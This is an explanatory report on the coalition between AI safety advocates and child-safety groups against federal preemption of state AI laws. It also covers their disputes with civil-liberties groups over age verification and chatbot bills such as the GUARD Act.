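# Child-safety alliances and the conflict between AI safety advocates and civil-liberties groups

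## Who are the three camps, and what does each want?

Since 2025, American AI safety organisations, which worry about catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence, have worked with child-safety groups to defend state AI laws against Congress and to win rules for chatbots. Civil-liberties groups, which defend privacy, anonymity and free expression, have usually taken the same side on state laws. But they disagree with many child-safety groups about age checks, identity documents and the monitoring of private conversations. AI safety advocates therefore have allies on both sides of a dispute that began well before chatbots.

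AI safety advocates include groups mainly concerned with large-scale harm from advanced AI and groups that campaign on it alongside other AI harms. The groups with a broader agenda have their own reasons to care about children and privacy.

### The terms of the dispute

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to remind teenagers that they are talking to software, and Congress then forbids states to regulate AI. The state's attorney general could no longer enforce the requirement, even if Congress had written no rule of its own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would keep states from acting even if Congress did nothing for the whole decade. Some preemption bills contain a carve-out, an exception that leaves certain state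 laws in force, such as those protecting children.

*Age assurance* means any method of finding out how old a user is. The weakest method is a box to tick beside "I am over 18". Age estimation infers an age from a face scan or from behaviour, while age verification relies on evidence such as an identity document, a bank record or a verified account. People often compare these checks to a bouncer looking at a customer's ID at a bar. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, rejects that comparison because a bouncer hands the card back, while an online checking service may store the information it receives.

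A *knowledge standard* is the legal test for when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. If a shop assistant sells beer to a boy in school uniform without asking his age, the shop can say under an "actual knowledge" test that nobody knew he was underage, but under a "knows or should have known" test the uniform is evidence against it. The few state laws on companion chatbots in force by February 2026 used actual knowledge, according to *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a survey by the Age Verification Providers Association, the age-checking industry's trade body. The SAFE BOTS Act, part of a federal package called the KIDS Act, uses the stricter wording. EFF's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (Mullin, 2026) argues that such wording pushes companies towards checking ages even where a bill says it does not require age checks.

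A *duty of care* is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A supermarket that leaves a spill on the floor all afternoon has probably breached that duty if a customer slips. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), as introduced in the Senate, would give online services a similar duty towards young users.

*Content scanning* is the automated inspection of messages, files or chats for prohibited material. A spam filter, for example, scans every incoming email to catch the few that are spam. Parental monitoring of chats is different but raises some of the same objections. The federal CHATBOT Act would require AI companies to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, and EFF objected that the archive would attract hackers and litigants.

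### AI safety advocates

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the clearest case of a group built around catastrophic risk. It has worked on extreme, large-scale dangers from new technology since 2014 and has gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to the audited figures in its *Finances*. Of that, $26.7 million went to other charities as grants and $5.8 million went to media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or AI developers.

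Much of its recent campaigning addresses ordinary voters. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced spending of up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It focused far more on jobs, families and children than on catastrophe. One of the two people it quoted was Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

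Encode AI has a wider remit. On its website, it warns that AI could "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty" and escape human control, a list that includes a concern of each of the three camps. It mainly drafts, sponsors and lobbies for legislation. It helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and an Illinois law that adds third-party audits. It also worked on a federal law against deepfake pornography and a provision about nuclear launch decisions. Its funders include FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Archewell Foundation, and it refuses corporate money.

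Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15 as a network of student volunteers. Some of its early work concerned civil liberties. Members of a North Carolina chapter told EFF that they had lobbied the Cary city council to adopt a model bill on police surveillance from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Encode later turned to uniting groups that already had a stake in AI policy. Revanur told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that the coalition included "family-first conservatives", bereaved mothers, singers and actors, and that its members had "very different terminal goals".

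Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded the third group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in late 2023. ARI describes itself in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, which covers current harms, national security and emerging risks, and names Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among its donors. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a $3 million grant over two years, filed under potential risks from advanced AI. ARI lobbies Congress directly, and a disclosure in the records of the U.S. Senate (2024) put its expenses at $230,000.

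Neither FLI's campaign announcement nor the mission statements of Encode and ARI take a position on age checks, but some people who campaign with these groups do. Andrews, in *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, reported that Garcia asked a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. FLI quoted her five months later. That doesn't mean FLI adopted her demand, but a civil-liberties group could reasonably wonder whether it had.

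### Child-safety groups

Common Sense Media is the best-known secular organisation in this camp. It rates films, apps and games for parents, publishes research and lobbies for legislation. Unusually for a campaigning charity, it gets only half its funding from philanthropy, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, and it has friendly relations with the industry. Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest were among the backers when it launched an institute to test the AI products that children use (Common Sense Media, 2026). The organisation says the institute keeps full editorial control over its results, and it bars current employees of funders from the advisory board. FLI and Encode would still turn down this money.

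Common Sense Media is also the clearest supporter of age checks among the secular groups. In January 2026 it and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure that would require chatbot companies to use age assurance, apply protective settings to users under 18 and submit to independent audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). The measure also included parental controls for monitoring children's use.

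Fairplay, which began by opposing marketing aimed at children, puts more emphasis on product design. In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), it responded favourably, with qualifications, to a Senate bill on companion chatbots and minors. Fairplay and seven co-signatories held that the most effective remedy was to prohibit design features that maximise engagement at the expense of young users. They wanted the bill's age-verification language to focus on keeping dangerous features away from minors. A ban on a manipulative feature can apply to everyone, in which case no one's age needs to be verified. Fairplay also works closely with ParentsSOS, a network of parents whose children died after online harms, and its main federal goal is a duty of care.

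The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) campaigns against pornography itself as well as trafficking and child sexual abuse. It works through a law centre and through state and federal lobbying (NCOSE, *2024 Press Kit*, 2024). NCOSE describes itself as nonsectarian and nonpartisan, but its goals overlap with those of religious conservatives. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops, for example, recommends mandatory age verification on pornographic websites (USCCB, 2026), and NCOSE has pressed the social network X for stringent age measures.

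Child-safety groups agree that companies should answer for harm to minors, but they disagree about age checks, specifically how much a company must first learn about its users.

### Civil-liberties groups

EFF, a member-supported organisation founded in 1990, has more than 32,000 members and works through lawsuits, policy letters and public campaigns. It is the firmest opponent of age assurance. Its briefing for legislators, *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026), found serious privacy, accuracy or security problems in every available method. EFF's argument starts with the point that a site must check every visitor, including adults, to exclude one age group.

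The ACLU makes similar arguments, often in court. It represented the challengers in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification for sexual content online. In *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026), the ACLU also told House members that it would count their votes on the bill in its ratings, because parts of the package would require or encourage age checks. Fight for the Future relies more on mass campaigning. It leads a coalition of more than 90 human rights, reproductive justice and LGBTQ organisations against online identity checks, and sees the GUARD Act as a Trojan horse for checking everyone (Fight for the Future, 2026).

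The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, shares the concern for privacy but is much more willing to support regulating chatbots. *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (EPIC, 2026) presents a model state law that EPIC wrote with Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America. The model law treats chatbots as products, holds their makers liable for injuries, and bans training on minors' conversations. More than 70 organisations endorsed the approach, including the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group. NCOSE's chief legal officer also supported it.

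EFF is warier of this kind of law. When senators narrowed the GUARD Act to companion chatbots, they also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF replied that heavy penalties under vague definitions would lead small developers to block teenagers altogether. It prefers targeted enforcement against bad actors and privacy law that covers all ages. It also regards some design mandates, such as limits on notifications for teenagers, as restrictions on speech, so it objects to some of the design rules that Fairplay prefers to age checks.

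EPIC also disagrees with EFF on age assurance itself. EFF wants to eliminate such systems, while EPIC wants any company that chooses to use them to respect every user's privacy and speech. In March 2026, EPIC joined Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy in asking the Federal Trade Commission for tighter rules on the data that age checks collect (EPIC, *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say*, 2026).

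### Where they agree and where they collide

The table gives tendencies, and most of its cells have exceptions.

| Question | AI safety advocates | Child-safety groups | Civil-liberties groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Favour; oppose broad preemption | Favour; oppose broad preemption | Defend states' power to legislate, but oppose some of the laws |
| Liability for chatbot makers | Tend to favour | Favour | Divided: EPIC favours product liability, EFF fears heavy penalties under vague rules |
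| Age checks | No common position | Mostly favour, but differ on how strict and for what | Oppose mandates; EPIC seeks privacy limits on checks |
| Content scanning and chat monitoring | No common position | Some favour | Tend to oppose |

The alliance works when the issue is federal preemption, shown in the top row. In June 2025 Encode (2025), Common Sense Media and Fairplay helped lead more than 140 organisations against the ten-year moratorium, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. EFF opposed a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In late 2025 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation urged the Trump administration not to impose a moratorium by executive order. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have stopped states from regulating AI developers for three years, the ACLU objected that it would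 block privacy, antidiscrimination and AI safety laws. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Yet child-safety and civil-liberties groups fight each other over the state laws that preemption would displace. For example, a broad federal ban could override a state mandate for age assurance on chatbots, like the one Common Sense Media wrote for California. EFF would defend California's right to pass such a law but oppose the law itself. To oppose preemption, a group only has to believe that states should be free to act, even if it dislikes many of the laws they pass.

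The common front is more fragile than the number of signatures suggests, because Congress can choose which state laws to displace. The FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave protections for minors alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Encode helped pass laws covering those three areas in California, New York and Illinois. In November 2026, Trahan proposed preserving any state law more protective than the federal one, which would remove much of the threat. Without that change, a child-safety group could keep nearly everything it wanted from the states while its AI safety partners lost what they care about most.

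## How did AI safety advocates and child-safety groups become allies?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would have covered both chatbot rules for teenagers and disclosure rules for developers of advanced models, so child-safety groups and AI safety advocates both had reason to oppose it. They organised against it together, and they have worked together against most later attempts to preempt state AI laws.

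### The ten-year moratorium

Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, led the first joint letter, which 77 organisations sent to congressional leaders on 21 May. The signatories warned that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control" (Common Sense Media, 2025). They wrote mainly about children, citing sexualised AI companions and the algorithms that choose what young people see on social media, among other examples. But they also mentioned protections for whistleblowers, a priority for AI safety advocates, who want AI company employees to be free to report dangers.

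Adam Billen of Encode made an argument that suited both camps. He said the public had relied for more than a decade on state governments for what little protection it had from social media, and that technology companies knew they could stall bills in Congress. If states lost the power to regulate AI, the companies would only have to keep Congress from acting.

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have to suspend their AI laws. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocacy groups quickly warned that states that regulated AI could also lose money from the whole $42 billion broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian,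 who applies the Byrd Rule, allowed the revised provision. By 27 June, when the four organisers sent a second letter, the coalition had more than 140 members.

Two days later Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. The compromise appeared to give child-safety groups what they had asked for.

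However, the exemption protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected that wording to produce a wave of lawsuits, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, restricts the use of AI tools to copy an artist's voice without consent. Tennessee wrote the law in response to AI, so it burdens AI systems on purpose, and a company could have argued that it failed the test. A law against sexual conversations between chatbots and children could have faced the same challenge. More than 130 organisations put this objection to Senate leaders on 30 June. ARI was now among the organisers, and FLI signed.

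Common Sense Media also rejected the compromise in its own name. Its founder, Jim Steyer, complained that the senators had written the new language without his organisation's input and said it would roll back what states had done for children (Common Sense Media, 2025). He said he had worked with both senators for years on federal child-safety bills and looked forward to continuing. His refusal helped the AI safety groups, because the compromise exempted child-safety laws but had no comparable exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. His objection, though, was that the child-safety exemption would fail to protect children, and he didn't say he would reject one that worked.

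Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and two colleagues that struck the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment.

### Who defeated it?

The lopsided vote is misleading, because Cruz himself was by then urging senators to remove the provision, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn not backed out, and that he blamed "outside interests", including China, California's Democratic governor and the leader of a teachers' union. Cruz had just lost the vote and isn't an impartial judge of why, but it is hard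 to dispute that Blackburn's decision determined the outcome.

She said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". All three groups had people lobbying for them. The coalition spoke for children, as did a group of parents whose children had died after online harms. According to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, the parents asked lawmakers to strike the provision. Among creators, Nashville's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act. Among conservatives, the commentators Steve Bannon and Mike Davis called the provision a "clear giveaway to tech giants", according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter from a majority of Republican governors and later credited Blackburn with "leading the charge". Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement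 Moratorium for Now* reported that 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed it.

The alliance probably had most influence in the last two days. Blackburn had defended her compromise by saying it protected children and artists, but organisations with a record of work on those subjects told her colleagues that the protection was defective. Axios reported that advocacy groups seized on this loophole before she withdrew from the compromise. That is consistent with the alliance having changed her mind but doesn't prove it. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* counted her among four Republican senators who had opposed the moratorium from the beginning, so she may only have returned to her original position. Musicians in her state also had as direct an interest as any child-safety group.

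It's therefore reasonable to give the alliance some, but not all, of the credit. It turned a technical defect in the exemption into a public objection within a day. The governors and attorneys general argued that Washington was taking power from the states, which gave Republicans a reason unrelated to AI to vote against their own leadership's bill. The AI safety groups contributed organisation and signatures, but there is little sign that fear of catastrophic risk swayed any of the senators who decided the matter.

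### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). President Trump endorsed preemption the next day. He had made no direct public statement on it during the summer, and IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that his support might persuade Republicans who had earlier opposed it.

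On 19 November, more than 200 organisations responded with a letter opposing federal preemption of state AI laws (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA*, 2025). The signatories included trade unions, civil rights organisations and environmental groups. They raised concerns about child safety and AI's effects on hiring, housing, healthcare and policing, and warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The defence bill text that Congress released on 7 December did not include preemption.

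Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws.

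Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before a court had decided either case, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one, Broadband Breakfast reported. The state may have had other reasons to change the law, which businesses had long disliked. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

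The coalition's next letter was narrower. On 4 February 2026, ARI and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, led 30 organisations in urging the Senate not to preempt state AI laws. The signatories compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They conceded that Section 230 had played an important role in the early internet, but argued that it had also let platforms avoid responsibility for foreseeable harm to families and that Congress should not give AI companies similar protection (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

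### The Great American AI Act

By May 2026, the coalition was lobbying a former ally, Representative Lori Trahan. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had helped to defeat the moratorium but was now negotiating a preemption bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), the signatories asked her to withdraw from the negotiations and reminded her of her "deep, trusted relationships" with survivor parents and children's organisations. ARI bought advertisements in Massachusetts making the same request.

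Trahan and Obernolte published their draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. It would also "federalize" the catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York and Illinois by making similar rules national. State laws on the deployment and use of AI would stay in force, as would general laws on privacy, civil rights and product liability.

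Many of the objections concerned the line between developing a model and deploying it. The draft defined development to include setting a model's training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. If a state forbade chatbots to discuss sex with children, the law would appear to regulate deployment, since it concerns how the product behaves when a child uses it. But if a company could only comply by training the model differently, its lawyers could argue that the state was regulating development.

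Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought that such arguments would often succeed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he cited a case in which California had banned the sale of certain pork. Federal law left slaughterhouse regulation to the national government, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban functioned as a command to slaughterhouses. Courts might likewise judge an AI law by its effect rather than its wording. Bullock concluded that the act would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. He was less sure that it would preempt chatbot laws such as Idaho's, which regulate chatbot operators but might require changes in training.

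Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* similarly argues that the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon, or from producing child sexual abuse material, is to train it not to. This is perhaps the best reason either camp has offered for working together, because if safety depends on training, a law that stops states from regulating training weakens protection against both dangers. The document also points out that AI companies would not need to win in court, since a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than face years of litigation.

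Bullock viewed the rest of the bill more favourably than most of its critics did. He considered its federal safety rules the best yet proposed, and thought most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk. He expected the same of child-safety groups, because child-safety laws would then be untouched. He attributed much of the resistance to the breadth of the preemption and to the laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

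The sponsors moved partway towards this in July with the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose preemption covers only certain obligations concerning catastrophic risk. The act exempts laws protecting minors, expressly including those on "age verification" and "parental controls". Unlike the June draft, it sets no expiry date for its preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that states would lose their powers immediately, while the new federal system of private auditors would take years to build. He also feared that loose drafting might extend the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the White House had meanwhile offered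 Congress preemption in exchange for federal child-safety laws.

### Who signed the letters?

Preemption itself does not seem to divide child-safety groups from civil-liberties groups, since they often sign the same letters about it. The table lists the main signatories from each camp on six letters sent between June 2025 and mid-2026.

| Letter | AI safety advocates | Child-safety groups | Civil-liberties groups |
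|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025, on the ten-year moratorium | Encode | Common Sense Media, Fairplay, NCOSE, Institute for Family Studies | Oakland Privacy |
| 30 June 2025, on the Blackburn–Cruz compromise | Encode, ARI, FLI | Common Sense Media, NCOSE, Institute for Family Studies | Access Now, Demand Progress, Oakland Privacy |
| 19 November 2025, on the defence bill | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsSOS | EPIC, Fight for the Future, Access Now, Center for Democracy & Technology |
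| 4 February 2026, on broad preemption | ARI, Encode, FLI, Alliance for Secure AI | Institute for Family Studies, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsSOS | No major group |
| 21 May 2026, to Trahan | Encode, FLI | Fairplay, NCOSE, ParentsTogether Action | Demand Progress, Oakland Privacy |
| Mid-2026, on the Great American AI Act | Alliance for Secure AI | Common Sense Media, NCOSE, ParentsTogether Action | Fight for the Future, Access Now |

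Five of the six letters carry signatures from all three camps. The last is the most striking because its signers include both NCOSE, which has pressed for strict age measures, and Fight for the Future, which campaigns against online identity checks. Both were willing to defend the states' power to legislate on AI.

The February letter is the exception, and its argument may explain why. Digital-rights groups have generally defended Section 230 as protecting online speech, so they would have had trouble signing a letter that blamed it for years of harm to families. Far more of them signed the November letter, which gave more space to discrimination and civil rights. Six letters are too few to establish a pattern, but civil-liberties groups seem to have responded more to a letter's argument than to its subject, preemption.

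An organisation's absence from a letter is weaker evidence than its signature, because it may have missed a deadline or preferred to write its own letter. ARI didn't sign the letter on the Great American AI Act, yet Carson publicly called the act's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Fairplay helped to lead the letter of 27 June but didn't sign the one sent three days later. EFF and the ACLU signed none of the six letters, although both have opposed preemption on their own.

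### What each ally supplied

Child-safety groups brought witnesses, including bereaved parents who could describe what happened to their own children, to a cause whose AI safety advocates mostly warn of disasters that have not happened. Megan Garcia, whose son died after becoming involved with a Character.AI chatbot, spoke in December 2025 in support of an "AI bill of rights" proposed by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. She told the audience that there had been an empty chair at her family's Thanksgiving table, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* (2025).

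DeSantis kept campaigning for his proposed AI bill of rights after Trump's executive order, and he appeared with a bereaved mother within days of the order's signing, according to News4JAX's *Gov. DeSantis holds roundtable in Jupiter* (2025). Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025) reported that another mother suing over Character.AI hoped every state would adopt such a bill, but said that protection also had to come from the federal level.

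Child-safety and family groups also had access to Republicans. Anti-pornography campaigners and Christian family organisations such as the Center for Arizona Policy signed the letters of June 2025, and they could speak to conservative legislators as supporters. Common Sense Media already had a working relationship with Blackburn and Cruz. An AI safety organisation founded a few years earlier would have struggled to build such connections before the vote.

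The AI safety groups contributed policy staff and money. Encode helped organise the 2025 letters, and ARI paid for the advertisements aimed at Trahan. FLI's campaign, Protect What's Human, began five days after the February 2026 letter with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Hardin, it put an initial six- or seven-figure sum into each of its first five states, where legislators were considering new AI laws. The passages that FLI released from the advertisements praised people who work and teach with their hands and did not mention superintelligence. FLI's budget was small compared with the industry's spending. In its letter to Trahan, the coalition put the midterm election spending of Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

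FLI then began working directly with DeSantis. In March 2026, he told Florida's state agencies to develop two projects with the institute (Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*). The first is a training course that teaches crisis counsellors to recognise when a chatbot has contributed to a patient's distress or emotional dependency. The second is a public form on which parents, teachers or anyone else can report harm from an AI product to the state, which will use the reports to inform future laws. FLI described this as the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation.

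FLI's work on counselling and reporting doesn't involve checking anyone's age. But Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights would bar minors from holding an account with a companion chatbot without a parent's consent, according to a Florida Senate summary, and a company can't apply that rule without some way of telling who is a minor. FLI's work doesn't commit it to the bill, although it does associate the institute with a politician whose other proposals civil-liberties groups have reason to examine closely.

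*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appeared the same month, is the alliance's broadest common programme. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations support it. Signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Its 33 principles cover the concerns of all three camps. They would prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely, forbid companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to AI, and give people power over their personal data. One principle calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

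A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 73% favoured protecting children from manipulative AI and 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. Since child protection was only slightly more popular than the central demand of AI safety advocates, the alliance may help them more by providing witnesses and political access than by giving them a more popular cause. The declaration contains no principle on age verification, so people who disagree on that issue can still sign it.

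## Which chatbot bills divide the allies from civil-liberties groups?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* leaves out age verification, but any law that treats minors differently from adults raises the question of how companies will know who is a minor. Two Senate bills take different approaches. The GUARD Act would require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses a companion chatbot and ban anyone under 18. The CHATBOT Act would let minors use chatbots with a parent's permission and let parents read their conversations, but it explicitly does not require companies to check ages.

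EFF opposes both the CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act. The AI safety groups ARI and Encode endorsed the CHATBOT Act, but the Alliance for Secure AI is the only AI safety group on the list of GUARD Act supporters that the bill's sponsor published.

### The GUARD Act as introduced

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and other senators from both parties. Hawley later offered a narrower substitute, which the Senate Judiciary Committee took up in April 2026. Some criticism of the bill still describes the original text. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both versions, with the original struck out.

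The original bill covered almost any chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation. Everyone in the United States who wanted to use one would have needed an account, and the company would have had to verify the user's age before opening it. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until their owners proved their age, and then review the accounts periodically.

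The bill would have required companies to check users' ages with a government identity document or another "commercially reasonable" method that reliably distinguished adults from minors. Having users tick a box or type in a birth date would not have been enough. Companies would then have had to keep minors away from any "AI companion", which the bill defined as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

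As written, the bill would still have let a 15-year-old use a homework assistant after an age check, provided the assistant wasn't a companion. EFF doubted this distinction would hold. It argued that the definition of a companion would easily cover ChatGPT, since people were already suing over claims that conversational AI manipulates users' emotions. It expected cautious companies to simply block teenagers, and thought the age checks would also reach search-engine summaries and customer-service chatbots.

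The sponsors had tried to leave out customer-service chatbots by excluding any chatbot that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) objected that the exclusion would not work as written. That seems right for many current products, because businesses often build these assistants on general-purpose models. If a customer can get an airline's assistant to write a poem, the assistant is not "unable" to respond on other topics. The committee kept the exclusion in the same form, although it matters less now that the age checks apply only to companions.

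### What the committee approved

The Judiciary Committee approved the substitute 22–0 on 30 April 2026, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched from the room. The main changes were as follows.

| Provision | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pass an age check | Users of any covered chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Accepted evidence | Government ID, or another reliable and commercially reasonable method | An identity document; bank, operating-system or app-store records based on one; or another commercially reasonable method |
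| Minors' use of AI companions | Banned | Banned |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that risks drawing minors into sexual conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or provides them with sexual material |
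| Crime concerning suicide and violence | Covers chatbots that encourage anyone | Covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under both versions, a company commits one of the crimes only if it knows what its chatbot does or recklessly disregards it.

Fight for the Future published its criticism the day before the vote. It warned of identity checks for anyone with an account on a platform that had any chatbot, and thought the bill might also cover internet service providers and blogs with comment sections. The warning was a plausible reading of the October text, but it greatly overstates what the committee approved. Under the approved version, someone who uses a chatbot only to search the web or draft letters would not have to prove their age unless the chatbot also met the definition of a companion.

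EFF acknowledged the narrowing but objected to parts of what remained, including the new definition of a companion chatbot. Under that definition, a chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of three things: show lasting affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persistent character while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

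EFF gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that sympathises with a frustrated customer. Whether the law would cover it depends partly on the word "sustained". A few sympathetic sentences might qualify if the word applies only to "relationship", but would be unlikely to qualify if it also applies to "emotional interaction".

General-purpose assistants are a harder case. Suppose a 16-year-old who uses one for chemistry homework tells it that her friends have stopped speaking to her. The assistant replies kindly, remembers the conversation and asks the next day how she is. She has made an emotional disclosure, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant has simulated a relationship. Facing a fine of up to $250,000 for each violation, its maker might verify every user's age, exclude teenagers or make the assistant less warm.

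The criminal provisions apply to all covered chatbots, not only companions, which gives companies another reason to check ages. A company that lets adults write erotic fiction with a general-purpose assistant would want to keep minors out, because a prosecutor might otherwise call it reckless. The April text therefore removes the legal duty to verify most chatbot users' ages but leaves companies some incentive to do so.

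### Identity, parents and penalties

EFF's main complaint is that the accepted forms of evidence are still tied to a person's real identity. This is true of the four methods the bill names, since the bank, operating-system and app-store records must all derive from an identity document. But the bill also allows any other commercially reasonable method that can establish "with reasonable certainty" that a user is an adult. A face scan might qualify, which would let a company comply without asking anyone for a document. The bill does not require companies to offer an alternative, though, so EFF is right to worry about people who have no current identity document or bank account.

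The sponsors address the privacy objection in the bill itself. Companies may collect only the data they need to verify a user's status or comply with the act. They must encrypt it in transit, keep it no longer than necessary and never sell it. The April text extends these duties to outside firms that do the checks, and bars firms based in or closely tied to certain foreign adversaries.

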